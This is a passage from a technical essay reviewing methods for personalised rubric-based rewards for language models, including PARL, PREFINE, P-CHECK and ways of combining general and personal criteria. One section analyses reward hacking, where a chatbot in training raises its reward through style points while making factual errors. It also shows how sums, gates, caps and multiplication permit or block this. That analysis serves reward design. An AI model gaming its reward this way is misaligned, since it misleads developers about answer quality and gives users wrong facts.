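The consistency test removes the criterion about the joke, and the margin removes the one about grammar. Both keep informality, which distinguishes people from chatbots but hardly distinguishes this reviewer from others. Only the criterion about advice for parents reflects this reviewer's personal preference.

PARL's published example has the same problem. The user reviews a *Justice League* disc, and the three criteria are casual language with contractions, short or medium sentences that tend to run on, and judging films by entertainment, pacing and suitability for families. The machine-written review is polished and praises "well-choreographed" action. Its style is easy to tell apart from the user's, but the first two criteria would also fit a large share of Amazon's reviewers.

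PARL-A's own results suggest that this happens often. The table compares three of the systems with the users themselves.

| Who wrote the text | Amazon | Reddit | Headlines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model with no user information | 27.2% | 21.9% | 33.1% |
| Same model, shown four of the user's texts | 32.5% | 26.7% | 46.8% |
| Model fine-tuned on many people's texts, shown four of the user's | 87.7% | 76.0% | 81.4% |
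| The user | 93.1% | 84.8% | 83.2% |

Showing the model the user's own texts added 5 to 14 points, and fine-tuning it on texts by thousands of people added another 35 to 55. If the criteria mainly captured individual style, we might expect the user's texts to help more. The results fit criteria that mostly capture how people in general write reviews, posts and headlines. They don't prove this, because fine-tuning may also have taught the model to make better use of the user's texts. Testing a fine-tuned model with no past texts, or with someone else's, would distinguish between these explanations.

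Other research on imitation supports the first part of this reading, that prompting alone produces weak imitations. *Catch Me If You Can?* (2025) gave language models a few samples from everyday authors and found that the models struggled to reproduce the authors' implicit style. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) reports that verification systems could still distinguish prompted imitations from the real author. Better-designed attacks are more successful, and *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) cites some that fooled such systems up to 78% of the time. A margin against weak imitations is easy to get by recognising machine text, so the margin against the strongest imitator is more informative.

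PARL fell behind the strongest imitator when it had none of the user's past texts and pulled ahead when it had ten. This counts against the idea that PARL detects only human writing, because a generator could learn general signs of human writing in training and apply them without reading anything by the user. The past texts may have helped by showing the user's individual style, or a type, such as "casual film fan", that hundreds of users share.

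Qiu and colleagues don't report an other-user comparison for written criteria, which would measure how often one user's criteria fit another user's texts. Their closest evidence is a map of the criteria's meanings, made by turning each criterion into a vector. PARL-0's criteria form one dense ball, while those of PARL-A and PARL-B spread out into clusters. Qiu and colleagues read this as evidence that the criteria are tailored to individuals, but the map shows only that the criteria differ in content. "Uses contractions" and "rarely uses formal transitions" could be far apart on the map even if both describe most users.

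*Can You Make It Sound Like You?* (Baumler, Bao and colleagues, 2026) includes the missing control, a comparison with other people's writing. In the study, 81 people wrote texts such as wedding vows and apology letters, some from scratch and some by editing a language model's draft. Similarity of style was measured with a model trained to recognise authors. Editing moved the drafts towards the participant's own unassisted writing, and the edited texts were closer to that writing than to other participants' unassisted writing. If people had only made the drafts sound more human, similarity to their own writing and to other participants' writing should have risen about equally. PARL's criteria could be tested with the same comparison without new data, because its datasets contain thousands of users.

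### Habits that depend on the task

A strict threshold works only if people write the same way in every context. Suppose someone writes six formal emails to a manager and four casual ones to a sister. At τ = 1, the test removes both "is formal" and "is casual", though the person may care strongly about each with the relevant recipient. At τ = 0.5, it keeps "is formal" and would apply it to emails to the sister as well. PARL partly avoids this problem because each of its datasets contains a single kind of writing, but an assistant's history usually contains several.

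*Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier method, PROSE, in which a model drafts a text, compares it with what the user wrote for the same task, and revises a description of the user's preferences until the draft matches the user's text or five rounds have passed. PROSE then splits the description into separate preferences. A judge scores how strongly each past text supports each preference, from −2 for a clear contradiction to +2 for clear support, and PROSE removes any preference whose average score falls below a threshold. It uses at most three past texts, all relevant to the current task, so emails to a sister needn't count against a preference for formality at work.

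This softer test made little difference. On a scale where 0% means writing without any stated preferences and 100% means writing with the true ones, it improved the texts by 1.7 points and the match between inferred and true preferences by 1.5. The gains were small partly because removing the preferences that failed the test barely changed the text. In the logs, these included "be concise and direct", which the model tended to follow anyway, and "include personal details about characters", which fitted only one passage and which the model did not follow elsewhere.

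The benchmark also can't show whether a consistency test separates quality from taste. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues excluded preferences that match a model's default behaviour and chose distinctive ones, such as writing like an old radio broadcast. That makes the effect of personalisation easier to measure, but it leaves out most of the general qualities that a consistency test would wrongly keep. GPT-4o played the users, following a fixed list of preferences for each task. Real people are less consistent, so the test might be more useful with them, or it might remove more of what they like.

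Another option is to write the condition into the criterion, as in "is formal when writing to a manager". Such a criterion can pass even at τ = 1 if the judge counts it as satisfied whenever the condition doesn't apply. But then a criterion with a rare condition passes almost automatically, as "uses rhyme in birthday messages" would on ten emails about work. The test should count only the texts to which the condition applies and require several of them, so it needs a longer history.

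### Writing one way and reading another

PARL learns how people write and describes the result as their preferences, but the two can easily differ. Person 2 in the earlier example prefers brief answers but might still write long, rambling reviews. PARL would then produce "gives full detail", the same mistake the label-consistency filter made for this person. PARL's Reddit instructions also include inconsistent capitalisation as a sample criterion, but someone may forget capital letters in every post without wanting a chatbot to do the same.

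Readers often like traits that PARL's margin counts as signs of machine writing. In *Communication styles and reader preferences of LLM- and human-authored COVID-19 information explanations* (2025), people who preferred the machine-written fact-checks praised their clear organisation, plain language and calm tone, and found some of the human-written ones scattered or angry. Someone who writes angry posts may well share these preferences as a reader.

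In Baumler and colleagues' study, the edited drafts still measured much closer in style to machine text than to the participants' own unassisted writing. Yet participants considered these drafts as representative of their personal style as what they had written alone. A rubric that rewards maximum distance from machine text could therefore reject drafts that the user would accept as their own.

How much this matters depends on the use. If a chatbot is drafting a review in the user's name, the user's habits are a sensible target, and all three of PARL's tasks are of this kind. If it is answering the user's questions, those habits are only weak evidence of what the user would like. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that only the user can define their own preferences, and they call PARL a proxy. They didn't ask any users whether the criteria were right or whether they liked the texts that met them.

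### Criteria from a simulated reader

*PREFINE* (Ueda and Takayanagi, 2025) personalises stories to a user's tastes. It gives a language model either one choice the user made between two plots, or four film synopses with the user's ratings and comments. The model is prompted to act as a psychologist and describe the user's tastes. In a second prompt, it plays the user and writes three to five criteria. The simulated user then criticises a draft story against these criteria and the model revises it, for up to seven rounds.

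PREFINE has no consistency test, so a criterion doesn't have to fit even the ratings it came from. The criteria in one published rubric are high stakes, "multi-dimensional" characters who challenge authority, innovative storytelling, nuanced treatment of moral issues, and characters who decide for themselves. Challenging authority and self-determination could reflect this reader's taste, but the rest would suit a general guide to good fiction.

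Ratings would allow a better consistency test than PARL's because they include things the person disliked. "Is grammatical" describes both the synopsis rated 9 and the one rated 2, so it can't explain the difference, and the test could drop it without a machine-written contrast. But "has a coherent plot" would pass if the film rated 2 was incoherent, even though most other viewers would have disliked that film too. And with only four ratings, a criterion that held or failed at random on each synopsis would match the split between liked and disliked one time in sixteen.

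Some check is needed because simulated users don't behave like real ones. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, had GPT-4o and 30 people edit summaries for a given audience. For children, the simulated editors' versions averaged 157 tokens (short pieces of text), and the people's averaged 88. Learning from past edits helped both tested methods with simulated editors, but only one with human editors, who mostly deleted sentences. The groups were small, and GPT-4o was playing a typical editor, not a particular person. Imitating one individual from four ratings is probably harder.

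PREFINE's results are nonetheless encouraging. Fourteen graduate students rated its stories 7.8 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.7 for stories revised the same way using a fixed rubric for general quality. GPT-4o's evaluations of a separate sample of stories showed no clear difference in general quality between the two methods, which suggests that PREFINE's higher ratings came from something other than general quality. The automatic tests give less clear evidence that the written criteria caused the improvement. On longer plots, a judge preferred the full method to a version without a rubric 69% of the time. On film synopses, however, the full method scored 7.49, about the same as the two versions without a rubric (7.49 and 7.53).

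Students who thought their rubric suited them also gave PREFINE's stories higher ratings. But each student saw only their own rubric, and a criterion like "multi-dimensional characters" would probably suit most of them. The students had all rated the same four synopses and read stories built on the same four premises. So Ueda and Takayanagi could have added a story revised with another student's rubric to see how much of the 1.1-point lead depended on using each student's own criteria.

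## Finding personal criteria by contrast with other people

Criteria that most people share can remain after PARL's comparison with machines, so removing them requires a comparison with other people. *P-Check* (Seo and Lee, 2026) introduces a method of the same name that writes a new checklist for each user and prompt. The method gives the most weight to criteria that separate the user's chosen answer from the rejected one and from answers written for people with different tastes. Seo and Lee warn that a checklist written from a preference pair may "entangle objective validity with subjective preference", and so end up measuring general quality.

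### Two preliminary tests

Seo and Lee first tested whether judges can work out a person's criteria from their history. They sampled 100 users from the filtered PRISM data in PersonalRewardBench, the benchmark built for SynthesizeMe. For each prompt, GPT-4o wrote one checklist justifying the answer the user chose (the oracle checklist) and another justifying the answer they rejected. People checked that the user's history plausibly supported both. Judges then saw the history and the prompt and had to pick the checklist that explained the user's choice, but they did little better than guessing.

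The paper concludes that judges struggle to infer personal criteria. That may be true, but this test made the task very hard. If a user's history supports both checklists, even a perfect judge may have to guess. A short history can fit several explanations, as person 1's choice of A over C did, and the result supports that at least as well as it supports the paper's conclusion.

In the second test, the judge picked the better of two answers to the same prompt. Giving it the oracle checklist notably improved its accuracy, while a persona written from the user's history and labelled pairs helped only a little.

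The checklist came from different pairs than the test used, but the two sets probably weren't independent. PRISM has at most four answers per prompt, and four answers make only two pairs with no answer in common. Seo and Lee required at least four pairs per prompt, so some pairs must share an answer. A checklist that justifies choosing A over C already describes A, which makes A against D an easy test.

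Unlike the persona, the checklist was also about the prompt, which gave it an advantage unrelated to the person. RubricBench's human rubrics were written from the prompt alone and described no user, yet they also made judges much more accurate. The second test shows that judges benefit from good criteria, but not whether those criteria are personal.

### Adding answers written for other people

P-CHECK first uses GPT-4o mini to summarize the content, style, tone and structure a user seems to like, based on their past choices. The model then receives this summary, a further prompt and the user's chosen and rejected answers, and writes a checklist of criteria that the chosen answer meets and the rejected one fails. If the checklist fails a label-consistency filter, GPT-4o mini tries again.

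GPT-4o mini is instructed to cite evidence for each criterion from the summary or the prompt, and to write as if it had never seen the two answers. It may therefore choose a criterion first and find the evidence afterwards. Up to this point, the process is close to OpenRubrics with a user summary added, and it can fail to separate quality from taste in the same way.

To find people who contrast with the target user, P-CHECK next groups the training users into ten clusters by their summaries and selects the cluster farthest from the target user's. It then represents each summary together with the current prompt as a vector and picks the three people in that cluster farthest from the target user. GPT-4o and Qwen3 13B write answers to the target user's prompt that suit those three people. These three answers and the one the user actually rejected are the four negatives.

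Nobody has confirmed that the target user would reject the three new answers, so Seo and Lee use them only to weight the existing criteria, never to propose new ones. This precaution is sensible, but it means the contrast can't add a criterion that is missing. Suppose someone chose B over C because C had an error. Nothing in that pair would lead the generator to write "is brief". Even if the three answers written for other people are all long, they can't add that criterion later, so it has to come from the user's summary.

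### Removing one criterion at a time

A judge scores the chosen answer and every negative from 1 to 10 on each criterion. P-CHECK adds up each answer's scores and averages the totals of the negatives. The weight of criterion k depends on its saliency:

saliency(k) = negatives without k / chosen without k − negatives with k / chosen with k

Each ratio measures how close the negatives come to the chosen answer. If they come closer when P-CHECK removes a criterion, that criterion was helping to keep them apart. (The published formula also adds a tiny constant to each denominator to avoid dividing by zero.)

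Suppose person 2 chose B over C, and the checklist contains "correct" and "brief". The third answer below was written for someone else and, like A, is correct but long.

| | Correct | Brief | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, chosen | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| C, rejected | 3 | 9 | 12 |
| Answer for another user | 9 | 3 | 12 |

The saliency of each criterion depends entirely on the negatives.

| Negatives | Saliency of "correct" | Saliency of "brief" |
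|---|---|---|
| C only | 9/9 − 12/18 = +0.33 | 3/9 − 12/18 = −0.33 |
| Answer for another user only | 3/9 − 12/18 = −0.33 | 9/9 − 12/18 = +0.33 |
| C and three answers for other users | 4.5/9 − 12/18 = −0.17 | 7.5/9 − 12/18 = +0.17 |

P-CHECK sets values below zero to zero and rescales the rest to add up to one. With C as the only negative, "correct" gets all the weight. The last row has the same mix of negatives as P-CHECK's real pool, and there "brief" gets all the weight, as intended.

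The result depends on the three new answers. If the distant users also like brief answers, the new answers won't lower the negatives' score on "brief", and the weight stays on "correct". If GPT-4o makes a factual mistake in one of them, "correct" becomes more salient, although the mistake has nothing to do with taste. The distance between users may also reflect what they talk about rather than how they like their answers, since the summaries cover topics as well as style.

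Saliency is also relative to the rest of the checklist. Rearranging the formula shows that a criterion gets a positive value only if the negatives do worse on it, compared with the chosen answer, than they do on the checklist as a whole. Suppose the chosen answer scores 9 on each of three criteria, and the negatives average 2, 3 and 5. The third criterion has a saliency of 5/18 − 10/27, or −0.09, so its weight is zero even though the chosen answer scores four points higher on it. Because saliency is relative, a checklist of only general qualities will still give at least one of them a positive weight, unless the negatives do equally badly on all of them.

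### Labels and a finished checklist

P-CHECK then turns the weights into labels. It ranks the criteria by weight and adds up the weights from the highest down. Criteria within the first 40% of the total are labelled "Essential", those between 40% and 90% "Important", and the rest "Optional". Seo and Lee train a small model, Llama 3.2 3B, to write the labelled checklist using only the user's summary and the prompt. The judge scores an answer on each criterion, and the reward is the weighted sum of those scores, with weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important and 0.3 for Optional. A criterion with zero saliency is labelled Optional, so it still has a weight of 0.3.

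The paper includes a successful example that its caption calls cherry-picked. In it, a user whose summary mentions concrete facts, historical context and clear organisation asks for something interesting about the band Guns N' Roses. The chosen answer lists facts about the band's career, and the rejected one is mostly about a single song.

| Label | Criterion | Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
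| Essential | Several distinct facts about the band | 8 | 3 |
| Essential | The band's influence and role in rock | 6 | 1 |
| Important | Covers sound, style and achievements | 8 | 7 |
| Important | Clear organisation | 9 | 2 |
| Important | Encourages further discussion | 2 | 1 |
| Optional | Confident tone | 9 | 7 |

With the published weights, the chosen answer scores 30.0 and the rejected one 13.1. Wanting several facts could be a real personal preference, because the user asked only for "something interesting" and one good story would do. Most readers want clear organisation. None of the criteria covers factual accuracy, and the chosen answer dates the band's formation to 1987, two years too late.

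### Accuracy on three datasets

Seo and Lee trained P-CHECK and most of its competitors on PRISM users only, then tested them on new users from three datasets. Two are the filtered PRISM and Chatbot Arena sets from PersonalRewardBench. The third is BESPOKE, a benchmark of search-based answers. These are the results with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge or reward model:

| Method | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
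|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Judge with SynthesizeMe persona | 55.2% | 58.8% | 54.7% |
| Judge with free-form reasoning | 55.5% | 55.8% | 61.4% |
| Reward model with SynthesizeMe persona | 62.7% | 56.4% | 50.5% |
| Judge with P-CHECK | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |

Averaged over the three datasets and two judge sizes, P-CHECK reached 63.6%, compared with 53.2% for the plain judge, a gain of 10.4 percentage points that the paper reports as a relative improvement of 19.61%. P-CHECK also beat VPL and PAL in every setting. It lost only on PRISM with the smaller 3B models, where it scored 60.9% and the reward model with personas scored 61.4%.

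The most informative comparison is with the judge that uses free-form reasoning. It had the same user summaries and training pairs as P-CHECK, but its helper model learned to write a prose explanation instead of a checklist. P-CHECK's lead of 6 to 14 points must therefore come from how it uses the information about the user, or from features of the checklist that would help with any user.

One such feature is that P-CHECK's judge gives each answer a separate score on several criteria and adds them up, whereas the plain judge picks one of two answers. Adding several scores averages out some of the judge's inconsistency, whatever the criteria are. A checklist written from the prompt alone and scored in the same way would show how much this contributes, but the paper doesn't include one.

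### How much the contrast adds

The ablations come closer to isolating the role of other people.

| | PRISM | Chatbot Arena | BESPOKE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain judge | 52.8% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Checklist without saliency weights | 60.0% | 58.5% | 66.7% |
| Weights without other users' answers | 63.5% | 59.6% | 72.2% |
| Full method | 65.1% | 61.6% | 75.5% |

Most of P-CHECK's gain comes from having a checklist at all. The answers written for other users, the part designed to separate taste from quality, add 1.7, 2.0 and 3.3 points, or between 13% and 25% of the total gain.

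The direction is the same on all three datasets, but the 95% intervals overlap on each. Incidental choices had effects of a similar size. When Seo and Lee tried other label weights on PRISM, reducing the weight for Optional criteria from 0.7 to 0.5 in one setting lowered test accuracy by 1.8 points, and reducing it further to 0.3 recovered most of that loss.

Even if the extra answers reliably improved results, the gain might not come from personalization. Four negatives give a steadier estimate of each criterion's weight than one does. The extra answers also come from capable models, so they may reduce the weight of criteria that any decent answer meets, whoever it was written for. Replacing them with three answers written for no particular user would test whether using distant users matters.

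### Gains on PRISM without personal directions

P-CHECK gained 12.3 points on the PRISM dataset, where RBD found no reliable benefit from personal terms. Both results can be right, partly because of how Ryan and colleagues filtered the data for PersonalRewardBench.

Removing the pairs on which five model judges all agreed pushes the accuracy of similar judges towards 50%. Suppose the five judges are all right on 40 of 100 pairs and all wrong on 15, and a typical judge gets 24 of the other 45 right. That judge's accuracy is 64% before the filter and 53% after. GPT-4o mini was one of the five judges, and without a checklist it scored 56.1% on the filtered PRISM pairs.

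The plain judge's 52.8% is therefore a poor guide to how many choices a model can predict without information about the user. A better guide is the pooled reward model that Ryan and colleagues trained, which scored 64.3% on PRISM with the 8B model and 61.7% with the 3B model, compared with 65.1% and 60.9% for P-CHECK. The P-CHECK paper includes the version of this reward model with personas but leaves out the one without. (The pooled model also did better on Chatbot Arena, but it had been trained on Arena data and P-CHECK had not.)

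Seo and Lee gave P-CHECK's checklists to four more models, and all five judges had accuracies between 63.2% and 65.1% on PRISM. GPT-4o gained 5.9 points, about half as much as Llama 3.1 8B, because it was more accurate to begin with. The checklists seem to bring every judge to about the accuracy that the pooled reward model reached without information about who was choosing.

This fits what RBD found. Eldagla and colleagues report that in one split of the PRISM data, the direction shared by all users predicted 63.3% of held-out choices, compared with 59.0% for the underlying Skywork reward model. P-CHECK's generator also learns from the choices of PRISM users, so it can learn what they have in common and write it into everyone's checklist.

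PersonalRewardBench's filter might also have made personal taste easier to find, because it keeps only prompts on which reasonable people could disagree about the best answer. RBD used PRISM without this filter. However, if taste mattered much more in the filtered pairs, a pooled model should struggle with them, and methods with user information should clearly beat it. P-CHECK does not clearly beat the pooled model on PRISM.

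P-CHECK can in principle capture preferences that RBD can't. RBD gives each person one fixed direction for all prompts, so it can't represent someone who likes brief recipes but long political analysis. P-CHECK generates new criteria for each prompt, but its generator receives only one general summary per user. If the summary omits this kind of pattern, the criteria change with the prompt in much the same way for everyone.

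In a failure case reported in the paper, a user whose summary mentions clear, factual information asks whether animals go to heaven or hell. The checklist's two Essential criteria require the answer to state that there is no scientific consensus and to explain the lack of evidence. The user preferred a short personal reply that animals "go to a happy place". P-CHECK gave that reply 8.5 and a neutral refusal 20.1. The summary influenced the checklist, but it carried over a preference from one kind of question to another. Seo and Lee suggest that the small generator may be unable to judge when a past preference applies.

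The P-CHECK paper also groups test users by how much history they had. P-CHECK's accuracy remained fairly stable as histories became shorter, while the accuracy of other methods fell. The paper interprets this as robustness, which would be useful for new users. But the stable accuracy could also mean that the checklist depends mainly on the prompt, because we would expect criteria drawn from a person's history to get worse with less of it.

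Of these explanations, better general judging accounts for most of the PRISM results with the fewest assumptions. It predicts the similar scores of the five judges, the match with the pooled model and the small effect of other users' answers. It doesn't rule out a personal contribution of a point or two.

### The largest gain

The 20-point gain on BESPOKE is harder to explain this way, because P-CHECK wasn't trained on BESPOKE's users. For *Bespoke*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 30 people search and chat through dedicated accounts over three weeks. Each person then wrote five short questions, along with a detailed description of what they wanted to know. The system under test receives the question and the person's search and chat history, but not the description.

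To get a range of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro invented other needs that the same question might express. It then wrote one answer for the real need and one for each invented need. The person who asked the question rated every answer from 1 to 5 on how well it met the need, its depth, tone and style of explanation. Seo and Lee averaged the four ratings and treated the higher-rated answer as the chosen one.

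So many of these pairs probably compare an answer to the user's real question with an answer to a different one. As with LaMP-QA, the test partly measures how well a system guesses the hidden part of the question. Three weeks of searches can help with that guess, and a checklist is a natural way to write it down. This personalisation is useful, but the need it meets may last only as long as the question.

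Kim and colleagues compared users' ratings with those of a GPT-5 judge that had no personal information. The correlation was 0.64 for tone but only 0.37 for meeting the user's need. When the judge also received the description of the need, a rubric and examples of the user's ratings, the correlations rose to 0.90 and 0.88. The judge could predict tone ratings fairly well without personal information, even though tone sounds like a matter of taste. It mostly lacked information about what the user was asking for.

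Some of the gain may not require any information about the user. A general rule might succeed by detecting whom an answer was written for, a problem Eldagla and colleagues avoided by using a shared pool of answers. In BESPOKE, a person described the real need in detail and a model invented the other needs, so answers to the real need might be recognisably more specific. Without a checklist, stronger judges also did better, with GPT-4o at 63.3% compared with 55.5% for Llama 3.1 8B.

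The test is also small. The evaluation set has 300 rated answers, two for each of 150 questions, which would make 150 pairs. Seo and Lee set aside 20% for methods that need examples, leaving about 120. With about 120 pairs, the margin of error for a score of 75% is about 8 points. The published margin of 2.3 points comes from repeated runs. A 20-point gain is too large to be chance, but the 3.3-point gain from using other users' answers could be.

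### Choosing and training answers

Seo and Lee also used P-CHECK to improve a chatbot's answers on BESPOKE. For best-of-n selection, P-CHECK picked one of the chatbot's ten answers. They also trained Llama 3.1 8B with direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts a chatbot directly from pairs of better and worse answers. For this training, each reward method decided which answer in a pair was better. BESPOKE's GPT-5 judge, given the description of the user's need, then rated the results.

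| Method used to pick answers | Best of 10, Llama | Best of 10, GPT-4o mini | DPO, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.6 | 51.7 | 51.6 |
| Free-form reasoning | 54.9 | 54.8 | 56.6 |
| P-CHECK | 59.8 | 57.3 | 61.2 |

These scores are five-point ratings multiplied by 20, so the largest improvement, from 51.6 to 61.2, equals a rise from about 2.6 to 3.1 out of 5. The best-of-n comparison somewhat favours P-CHECK, because P-CHECK scored the ten answers one at a time, while the free-form method picked from all ten at once. In the DPO test, where every method labelled pairs, P-CHECK still led by 4.6 points.

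The reward evidently helps produce better answers. It is less clear whether they are better for this user in particular, since Ma and colleagues raised a similar personalisation score with reward models that had no user information. A pooled reward model would have been a good comparison, but all the reward methods in this test used some information about the user.

The checklist also works as written feedback. The chatbot improved its first answer more when it revised using P-CHECK's criteria than when it used a SynthesizeMe persona. Revising without outside feedback often made the answer worse. A good impersonal checklist might improve answers as much as P-CHECK's criteria did.

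### Another user's checklist

In Seo and Lee's method, the contrast with other people affects only the weights used in training. They don't test whether a finished checklist fits its own user better than it fits others, and they report no results, in the paper or its appendices, for a judge using a checklist written for someone else.

The one direct check of the checklists' quality has the same gap. GPT-5 scored them against the oracle checklists from the preliminary tests. P-CHECK got 3.81, the same small model without P-CHECK's training got 2.70, and GPT-4o mini got 3.54. The training clearly helped the generator write checklists like the oracle ones. But an oracle checklist explains one choice, so it can include criteria for general quality as well as personal taste. GPT-5 didn't compare the checklists with oracle checklists for other users.

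The other-user comparison would be easy to run, because the generator needs only a summary and a prompt. It could receive person 2's prompt with person 1's summary, and the judge could score person 2's answers with the resulting checklist. A third version, without any summary, would show how much the prompt alone contributes. If all three versions reached about 65% on PRISM, P-CHECK would be a good general judge, but its accuracy would not depend on user histories. If the user's own checklist reached 65% and the others reached 60%, about five points would depend on having the right person's summary.

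The other users should be chosen at random. Using the distant users that P-CHECK already retrieves would exaggerate the benefit, because their checklists may reward the opposite of what the target user likes. A generic checklist would then look personal only because it did better than one that contradicts the target user's preferences.

The difference could be small, since the personas that Ryan and colleagues generated suited random users almost as often as the users they were written for. P-CHECK's summaries come from the same kind of history, although its training may help them capture more of what is distinctive about each user.

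Community Alignment would allow both the test and a stronger version of the method. Many of its annotators judged the same answers, so answers that other people chose could replace the ones GPT-4o wrote for them. A criterion that separates person 2's choice from person 1's would then describe an actual disagreement between them. It would still have to predict person 2's choices on other prompts before we could call it a preference.

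## Using the two parts in one reward

After sorting criteria into general and personal ones, a developer still has to decide how much each should count. For every rubric reward, *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) separates the choice of which criteria the judge checks from the choice of how the developer combines the verdicts into one number. The second choice determines whether an answer can make up for a factual error by matching someone's taste.

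### Sums, gates and separate scores

Person 2 from the earlier example likes brief answers but still ranks A, which is long and correct, above C, which is brief and contains an error. Suppose their rubric gives 3 points for "contains no factual errors" and 1 point for each of four personal criteria: brevity, no preamble, no headings, and plain words.

| | No factual errors | Personal criteria met | Weighted sum | Gate |
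|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: correct, long | pass | 0 of 4 | 3 | 3 |
| B: correct, brief | pass | 4 of 4 | 7 | 7 |
| C: brief, factual error | fail | 4 of 4 | 4 | 0 |

The weighted sum puts C ahead of A, because its four style points outweigh the three it loses for the error. With a gate, the personal criteria count only if the answer passes the general one, so C gets nothing. A developer who wants separate scores can report the first two columns side by side. B wins under every design, so the choice of design matters only when the chatbot hasn't produced an answer like B.

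During training, a chatbot that often gets facts wrong can still raise its reward by satisfying easier criteria. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* counts this as reward hacking, which means raising the reward without getting better at what the reward was meant to measure.

Published rubrics allow the same trade. Gunjal and colleagues told their generator that missing an "Essential" criterion invalidates an answer, and that style belongs under "Optional". But in their sodium bicarbonate example, failing an Essential criterion takes only 1.0 of 5.3 points off the weighted sum. An answer that recommends the wrong amount but meets every other criterion scores 0.81, the same as a correct answer that lacks the step-by-step calculation and the optional remark.

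Raising the weight on correctness to 5 would put A ahead of C, but only until the generator adds a few more personal criteria. *QUBRIC* (2026) describes a sum that avoids this by averaging each group of criteria before combining them:

reward = α × (average over global criteria) + β × (average over prompt-specific criteria)

With α = 0.6 for general criteria and β = 0.4 for personal criteria, the formula gives A 0.6, B 1.0 and C 0.4, however many personal criteria there are. This protection against C outscoring A disappears when more general criteria are added. If "contains no factual errors" is one of five equally weighted general criteria and C passes the other four, the error lowers C's score by only 0.12, to 0.88, and C beats A again.

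A gate doesn't have this weakness. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer scores below half on any essential criterion, or gets only partial credit on two or more. Otherwise the reward is the answer's weighted sum.

However, a gate magnifies the judge's mistakes. If a judge correctly passes a satisfied criterion 95% of the time, a gate with five criteria will wrongly fail about 23% of sound answers. A gate also gives an answer with a wrong date the same zero as one with a dangerous dose. If every sampled answer to a prompt fails, the chatbot learns nothing from that prompt, because common training methods reward an answer for scoring above the others.

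Some developers use a cap as a compromise. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, an answer that fails a must-pass criterion can't score above a cap such as 0.60. That cap would be too high for person 2, since C earns 4 of 7 points (0.57) and A earns only 0.43. The cap has to be lower than the score of a correct answer that matches none of the person's tastes. The benchmark also has true gates, such as a requirement that the project's existing tests still pass. A program can check these gates, so the judge's errors matter much less than they would for an open-ended answer.

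Multiplying the two parts gives a more gradual version of the gate. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) compares adding a length term to the task reward with multiplying the two. With addition, the model quickly learned to write shorter answers and its task performance collapsed, whatever the weight on length. Multiplication removes the incentive to give short, wrong answers. For person 2, we could multiply the general score by a factor that runs from 0.5 when no personal criteria are met to 1 when all are. A would then get 0.5, B 1 and C 0. If the factor could fall to 0, A would tie with C.

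Separate scores suit evaluation better than training, which eventually needs one number. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instructs its judge to deduct 3 to 4 points for a factual error and to score personalisation on a separate scale from −5 to 5. Simply adding the two would let excellent personalisation offset an invented fact. Keeping them separate shows that someone has to decide how to rank A and C, but it doesn't determine the ranking.

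### Why correctness can end up with a low weight

In these examples, a person set the weights after deciding that facts matter more than style. Methods that learn weights from how well criteria distinguish between answers or people can produce the opposite result. For example, P-CHECK's saliency weighting can give correctness no weight because everyone wants it.

The same thing happens when a method compares answers rather than people. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) borrows a model from exam scoring, where a question that every student gets right can't separate strong students from weak ones. The method gives more weight to criteria whose verdicts better distinguish the chatbot's current answers. It raised the average score across four rubric datasets by 1.7 points over standard training, with larger gains on hard criteria.

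A low weight on correctness does no harm when ranking answers that are all correct, but it can do harm if the weight is then kept fixed and applied to an answer with an error. Yazdani and colleagues also assume that all the criteria in a rubric point towards one shared target. "Is brief" and "contains no factual errors" may do so for person 2, but brevity makes an answer worse for person 1.

*Personalized Memory Rubrics* (2026), which concerns what an assistant should remember about each user, separates shared criteria from personal ones and keeps both. A language model first compares failures across several users and puts the ones that recur into a universal layer. It is then given that layer and one user's data, and has to find what this user needs that the universal rules don't cover. A developer could reject answers that fail the universal criteria and use the personal ones to rank the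 rest.

Criteria with equal weights may still have unequal influence. *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that a judge may separate good from bad answers by a wide margin on one criterion and a narrow one on another. If a judge gives 0.95 to brief answers and 0.05 to long ones, but only 0.6 to accurate answers and 0.4 to inaccurate ones, brevity counts 4.5 times as much as accuracy in an unweighted sum. This imbalance is plausible because model judges agree more about verbosity than about factual accuracy.

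### Learning weights from labels

Cao and colleagues tested how much a judge improves when only the weights change. They kept each judge's readings of the 87 attributes in JudgeProfile and fitted new weights to the reference labels of each of the 17 datasets. On held-out pairs, average agreement with the labels rose from 66.48% to 71.97%, and all 21 judges improved. One dataset, RM-Bench, inflates this gain because obvious differences in style are nearly enough to predict its labels. Without RM-Bench, the average gain is 3.99 points.

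They also compared reweighting with fine-tuning, which changes the judge itself. The number of labels is per dataset.

| Judge | Original | Reweighted, 32 labels | Reweighted, 256 labels | Fine-tuned, 256 labels | Reweighted, all labels | Fine-tuned, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 4B | 63.8% | 66.0% | 67.8% | 65.7% | 69.5% | 72.9% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 66.7% | 67.2% | 70.8% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 73.5% |
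| Qwen3.5 27B | 70.8% | 70.0% | 72.5% | 71.0% | 74.3% | 75.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.2% | 64.8% | 72.0% | 68.5% |

Reweighting beat fine-tuning on all four judges with 256 labels, but fine-tuning won on three of them when all the labels were used. Cao and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum is too simple to use the extra data, since one set of weights can't express trade-offs that vary between prompts. A weighted sum also can't express a gate, in which style counts only when the facts are right.

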